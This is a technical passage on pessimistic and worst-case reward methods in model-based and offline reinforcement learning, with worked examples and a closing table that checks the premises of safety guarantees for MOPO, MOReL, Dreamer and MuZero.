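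The closest published experiments change the reward in the environment and let the agent learn about the change. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a measure of how well agents adapt to a local change of this kind and applied it to MuZero. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) modified the set-up for a simulated arm that earns a reward of 1 for every step its tip spends on a target. It also plots DreamerV2's learned reward after each phase, which helps show whether the reward head has learned the change.

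In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer performed near-optimally on the arm task and then failed to adapt to a local change. The paper attributes this to interference from old records, which contradict the new ones, and to forgetting, since an agent that discards the old records loses what it knew about everywhere else. PlaNet has no actor, so an outdated actor can't explain its failure. This suggests that planning with the reward head at every step doesn't help if the head hasn't learned the new reward. Editing the head directly avoids this problem and isolates the head's effect on behaviour.

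A retrained offline agent may respond weakly only because its dataset contains few alternative behaviors, as with the hopper trained on negated rewards. The dataset for this test should therefore contain many successful journeys to both goals.

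## Do these agents inherit the guarantees of worst-case reward methods?

A worst-case reward method starts from a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that the designer considers possible, and solves the *max-min* problem

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R} J_r(\pi)$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. If the true reward function $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal R$, the chosen policy's true return is at least the worst-case return of every policy, including one that is already in use.

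An agent with a penalised reward head doesn't search over reward functions, but in one simple case it solves the same problem.

### When a penalty is a worst case

Suppose the transitions are known, but the designer knows each reward only to within an interval from $\hat r(s,a) - u(s,a)$ to $\hat r(s,a) + u(s,a)$. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ visits a state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The return is then

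$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The visit counts are never negative, and each reward can vary within its interval independently of the others. The sum is therefore smallest when every reward is at the bottom of its interval:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R} J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a) - u(s,a)\big] = J_{\hat r-u}(\pi)$$

The worst-case reward function, $\hat r - u$, is the same for every policy, so an agent can solve the max-min problem by training on it. Training with a penalty of $\lambda u$ solves the same problem for intervals $\lambda$ times as wide. Training with any reward penalty therefore solves some worst-case problem exactly, though the true reward may lie outside the intervals.

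If it lies inside, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest true return. Then

$$J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r-u}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r-u}(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - 2\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

This has the same form as MOPO's theorem, with reward errors in place of transition errors. The first step requires the intervals to be correct wherever $\hat\pi$ goes, and the last step requires the same for $\pi^*$, but the designer knows neither policy in advance.

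The intervals can also discard useful information. Suppose a robot has two reward heads. One predicts a reward of 10 for reaching the red door and 0 for the blue door, and the other predicts the reverse. Reaching both doors gives a total reward of 10 whichever head is right, so a max-min agent that considers only these two reward functions visits both. If the agent instead subtracts the heads' standard deviation from their mean for each door separately, it gets 5 − 5 = 0 for both and has no reason to move. This happens because the intervals include a reward function that gives 0 for both doors, which neither head predicts.

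### Equal uncertainty everywhere

Suppose the designer is equally unsure about every reward, so the penalty $u$ is constant. Every policy then loses $Tu$ in an episode of exactly $T$ steps, or $u/(1-\gamma)$ if the interaction never ends. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the agent behaves as it would without a penalty. With $u = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed return of a never-ending interaction falls by 10 with no change in behaviour, so a large penalty doesn't imply that the agent is cautious. The penalty changes the agent's choice only if some policies collect more of it than others.

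This result depends on episodes having a fixed length. Suppose one policy finishes an episode in 5 steps with a total reward of 10, while another continues for 50 steps and collects 15. With a constant penalty of $u = 0.2$ per step and no discounting, the penalised returns are 9 and 5, so the penalty favours finishing early. That may be harmless in a game, but a walking robot can end its episode early by falling over.

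### Estimating the penalty from data

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows how to obtain a valid penalty from a dataset when the agent learns both the rewards and the transitions. The paper analyses pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the method that avoided the lava in the grid world with false labels.

In an episode of $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues call PEVI's penalty $\Gamma_h$ an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated reward plus next value, at every state-action pair and every step $h$. The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at most

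$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the best policy's trajectories in the real environment, so the data must cover what the best policy does but can be sparse elsewhere.

Without a penalty, an agent tends to choose actions it has overrated, as in the earlier example of the familiar and unfamiliar plans. Jin and colleagues call this a *spurious correlation* because the same data determine both the agent's errors and its choice. They prove that a valid penalty removes this correlation's contribution to the shortfall.

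For larger problems, they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. The penalty is then

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\,\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features and the matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how often the data contain each combination of them. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this simplifies to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of records of the pair. As long as the data cover the best policy's features, four times as much data halves the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

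The theoretical weight is proportional to $dH$, so with 20 features and 100 steps it is about 2,000, even if the unspecified constant is 1 and we ignore a logarithmic factor. The agent would then need about 4 million records of each relevant pair to bring the penalty below 1 per step.

A penalty can be smaller if it accounts for how much outcomes vary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty of about $H/\sqrt n$ with one that replaces $H$ by the standard deviation of the reward plus the next value. With $H = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ records and a standard deviation of 5, the penalties are roughly 1 and 0.05. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs in the second penalty because noisy outcomes make an average less accurate, but dividing by $\sqrt n$ makes its effect vanish as data accumulate. MOPO's penalty uses a predicted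 standard deviation without this division, so the penalty never vanishes in a random environment.

The guarantee doesn't need a world model either. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes pessimistic Q-learning, which subtracts penalties from value estimates without building a transition model. But the guarantee relies on Jin and colleagues' assumption that the recorded rewards and next states come from the true environment.

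### Learning the reward from human comparisons

Often nobody can write down a numerical reward, but people can say which of two options they prefer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study pessimism in this setting. They assume that the reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ for known features $\phi$ and an unknown list of weights $\theta$. A person prefers option 1 to option 0 with probability

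$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

For example, if the options have rewards of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

The agent first finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the recorded choices most likely. It then forms a set of weights around $\hat\theta$ that contains the true weights with high probability. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in the others. For each policy, the agent computes the return under the least favourable weights in the set, which has a simple form:

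$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot x_\pi - f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}x_\pi\big\|, \qquad x_\pi = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(s,\pi(s))\big] - v$$

Here $f$ sets the size of the set, $\Sigma$ measures how well the comparisons cover each direction, and $v$ is a reference point. This is a max-min problem over reward functions, and the solution is again an estimate minus a penalty. The penalty applies to the policy's average features rather than to each step, so errors at different steps can cancel.

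The reference point is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two options have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them reveals nothing about the first feature, which they share. Suppose $f = 0.5$ and we add 0.01 to the diagonal of the coverage matrix so that it has an inverse. Without a reference point, the penalties are 5.02 and 5.00, which are large but almost equal, much like a constant $u$. With the second option as the reference point, the penalties are 0.50 and 0.

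The choice of $v$ can therefore change the agent's decision. If the first option looks better by 0.3, the agent picks it without a reference point but picks the second option if that is the reference. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting a constant from the features leaves the policy unchanged. This is true of an agent without a penalty, but not of the pessimistic agent in this example. A reference point makes the agent cautious about improvements on a familiar option, which is probably what a designer wants.

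The bound on the agent's shortfall is proportional to $f$ times $\|\Sigma^{-1/2}x_{\pi^*}\|$, so the comparisons must cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, from about 5 for rewards between −1 and 1 to about 150 for rewards between −5 and 5. This factor appears because people almost always choose an option that is far better, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

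Zhu and colleagues mostly analyze single decisions. For sequences of decisions, they assume that the transitions are known, whereas MOPO's proof assumes that the reward is known. They say their method may not be directly usable with a neural reward model, and suggest approximations such as CQL or a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### A small average error can hide a large loss

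Zhu and colleagues also show that fitting the reward well isn't enough to produce a good policy. They construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each size, the fitted reward converged to the true one by their measure, but the policy that maximized it stayed poor.

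Both results can hold because the measure of error gives more weight to what the data cover well. If an action appears in one of $n$ comparisons, its squared error has a weight of only about $1/n$ in the average, so the average can approach zero even if the estimate for that action never improves.

A reward head's low test error can mislead a designer in the same way. Suppose action A makes up 99.9 per cent of the data and has a reward of 5, which the head predicts correctly. Action B makes up the other 0.1 per cent and has a reward of 0, but the head predicts 10. The average error is only 0.01, yet an agent that maximises predicted reward always takes B and receives 0.

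B could be rare enough in the data to keep the average error below any limit the designer sets. A low average error is a useful guarantee only if there is also a limit on how far the policy moves from the data. If the policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, its average error is at most $C$ times the test error. A policy that always takes B visits it 1,000 times as often as the data do, so its error can be as large as $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, and here it is 10.

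### Hypotheses about everything new

Five reward heads can all predict high reward for a worthless plan because they extrapolate in the same way. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) avoid this problem by considering a far larger set of hypotheses. Their agent is an idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power. It starts with an infinite list of possible world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history, and it shifts weight to the models that predict well.

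To choose an action, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps the first three. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. The worst case covers rewards and transitions together, because each model predicts both.

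The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Suppose a robot in a chemical plant has never opened a certain valve. Its list of models contains the true model $\mu$ and another model $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions until the valve opens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The robot's history fits both models equally well, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, so opening the valve has a worst-case value of 0. Real rewards are always positive in this setting, so any plan with a positive worst-case value is better than opening the valve.

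The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true model. The designer doesn't need to know which event is dangerous, as long as the event is simple enough for the models in the list to detect. But the required threshold can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the bound on the probability of failure at 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of actions chosen by a mentor beforehand could make the weight of the true model much larger.

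The design relies more on the mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe. With $\beta$ so close to 1, every action may have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent then lets the mentor choose. It also asks the mentor to choose when its guess at what the mentor would achieve exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. The mentor's actions provide experience that such a cautious agent would never gather alone. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much recorded reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

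The agent doesn't just copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to pick between two actions, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent learns to pick the heads action more than half the time, since both actions have precedents.

MOReL's HALT state is a crude practical counterpart to $\mu_E$, because everything after an unfamiliar step also gets a very low reward. But a rollout enters HALT only if the networks disagree enough, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent considers $\mu_E$ even when every other model predicts a good result.

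An agent with this protection can be run only with very simple sets of models, and its performance guarantee holds only in the limit and only if the true environment is in the set. The agent would avoid a treatment that no doctor has tried, just as it would avoid a disaster, because both are unprecedented. It also doesn't correct a wrong reward that it has already observed. If a running robot's recorded reward leaves out joint wear, the true model in Cohen and Hutter's sense leaves it out too, because that model predicts the recorded reward.

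### Robustness without a reward head

A designer can get some protection against reward errors without estimating them, by restricting the policy. Suppose an agent in a single state maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy and $\tau$ sets the strength of the restriction. Writing out the KL divergence turns this into an ordinary expected reward, with $r$ replaced by

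$$r'(a) = r(a) - \tau\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The altered reward $r'$ is lower for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and higher for the others. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that $r'$ is the least favourable reward function in a particular set. Restricting the policy therefore solves a max-min problem over rewards, including for sequences of decisions.

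Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy takes each half the time, and $\tau = 1$. The best policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. The altered reward is 1.62 for both actions, so no other policy could do better against it. The policy earns at least 1.62 under every reward function $r'$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\tau} \le 1$$

This set is an odd choice for a designer, because a reward function in it can lower the reward of one action only if it raises that of another. If the first action is actually worth 1.8 and the second is worth 1 as predicted, the condition fails and the policy earns 1.58, below the lower bound of 1.62. Optimisers exploit this kind of error, where one reward is too high and the others are correct. But the guarantee weakens gradually. The lower bound falls by $\tau$ times the logarithm of the sum above,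 in this case to about 1.51.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine prove a similar result for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is the policy's *entropy*, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. An earlier version of the result appears in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019). Eysenbach and Levine state that such agents aren't robust to the reward function they train on. Brekelmans and colleagues disagree. When they measure randomness relative to a reference policy, the set of rewards the agent is robust to includes the training reward, and a stronger restriction gives more robustness, as expected.

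Eysenbach and Levine also tested agents on four simulated control tasks under the least favourable reward, $r - \ln\pi$. Agents trained with the entropy bonus did well, while standard agents did not. But the average of $r - \ln\pi$ is the expected reward plus the entropy, which the successful agents were trained to maximise. The test confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence that the agents would cope with a realistic mistake in the reward.

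The restriction can still help with a mistake like the one about action B. The table uses the action frequencies in the data as the reference policy.

| Strength $\tau$ | How often the agent takes B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 13% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.9 |

A strong restriction nearly removes the loss without any estimate of the reward head's error, but a weak one barely reduces the loss. The designer can't tell from the small average error how strong the restriction needs to be. A strong restriction would also hold the agent back just as much if B were really worth 10.

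MOPO's implementation probably gets a little of this protection from the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic. The equivalence doesn't hold exactly for Dreamer 4's KL term, because Dreamer 4's actor uses only the sign of each advantage.

### Checking the premises

For a penalised agent to have the guarantee of a worst-case method, the reward that the designers intend must lie in the set. Its distance from the predicted reward has two parts:

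$$|\hat r - r_{\text{intended}}| \;\le\; |\hat r - r_{\text{recorded}}| + |r_{\text{recorded}} - r_{\text{intended}}|$$

An ensemble or a count of records can at best estimate the reward head's prediction error. The designers have to rule out or bound errors in the labels by other means.

The penalty must then be large enough to cover the prediction error wherever the learned policy goes. The agent also learns its transitions, so the penalty must cover errors in those too. A larger penalty brings more reward functions into the set but lowers the guaranteed return.

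The comparison with the best policy also assumes that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest penalised return. If the agent's penalised return is 3 below the highest possible, its guarantee relative to the best policy weakens by 3. The first step of the earlier chain of inequalities, $J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\hat r-u}(\hat\pi)$, holds even for a badly optimised policy. But to use this bound, the designer needs an accurate estimate of the penalised return. If a value head overestimates it, the guaranteed return looks higher than it is.

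Finally, the deployed agent has to follow the policy that the theory describes. PEVI uses a formula to pick an action in every state, and Cohen and Hutter's agent solves its max-min problem again at every step. But a trained actor may depart from the best penalised policy, especially in unfamiliar states.

The table applies these premises to the agents in their published forms.

| Agent | Is the intended reward recorded? | Does a penalty bound the prediction error? | Does optimisation succeed? | Does the deployed agent behave as analysed? |
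|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Assumed | In the theory; the implemented penalty has no guarantee and responds little to reward errors | Assumed; the implementation relies on a bootstrapped value head | Not guaranteed in new states, where the actor chooses alone |
| MOReL | Assumed | In the theory, for transitions only; the practical detector ignores the reward | Not required, as the bound includes the planner's shortfall | Not guaranteed in new states, where the actor chooses alone |
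| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | Assumed | No penalty; Dreamer 4's KL term gives limited protection against some reward errors | No guarantee; the actor depends on a critic trained in imagination | Not guaranteed in new states, where the actor chooses alone |
| MuZero | Assumed | No penalty | Only approximately, through a limited search and a value head | The search uses the predicted rewards and values at every move, but these may be wrong in new states |

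The first column is the same for every agent because none of them can compare the recorded reward with the intended one.
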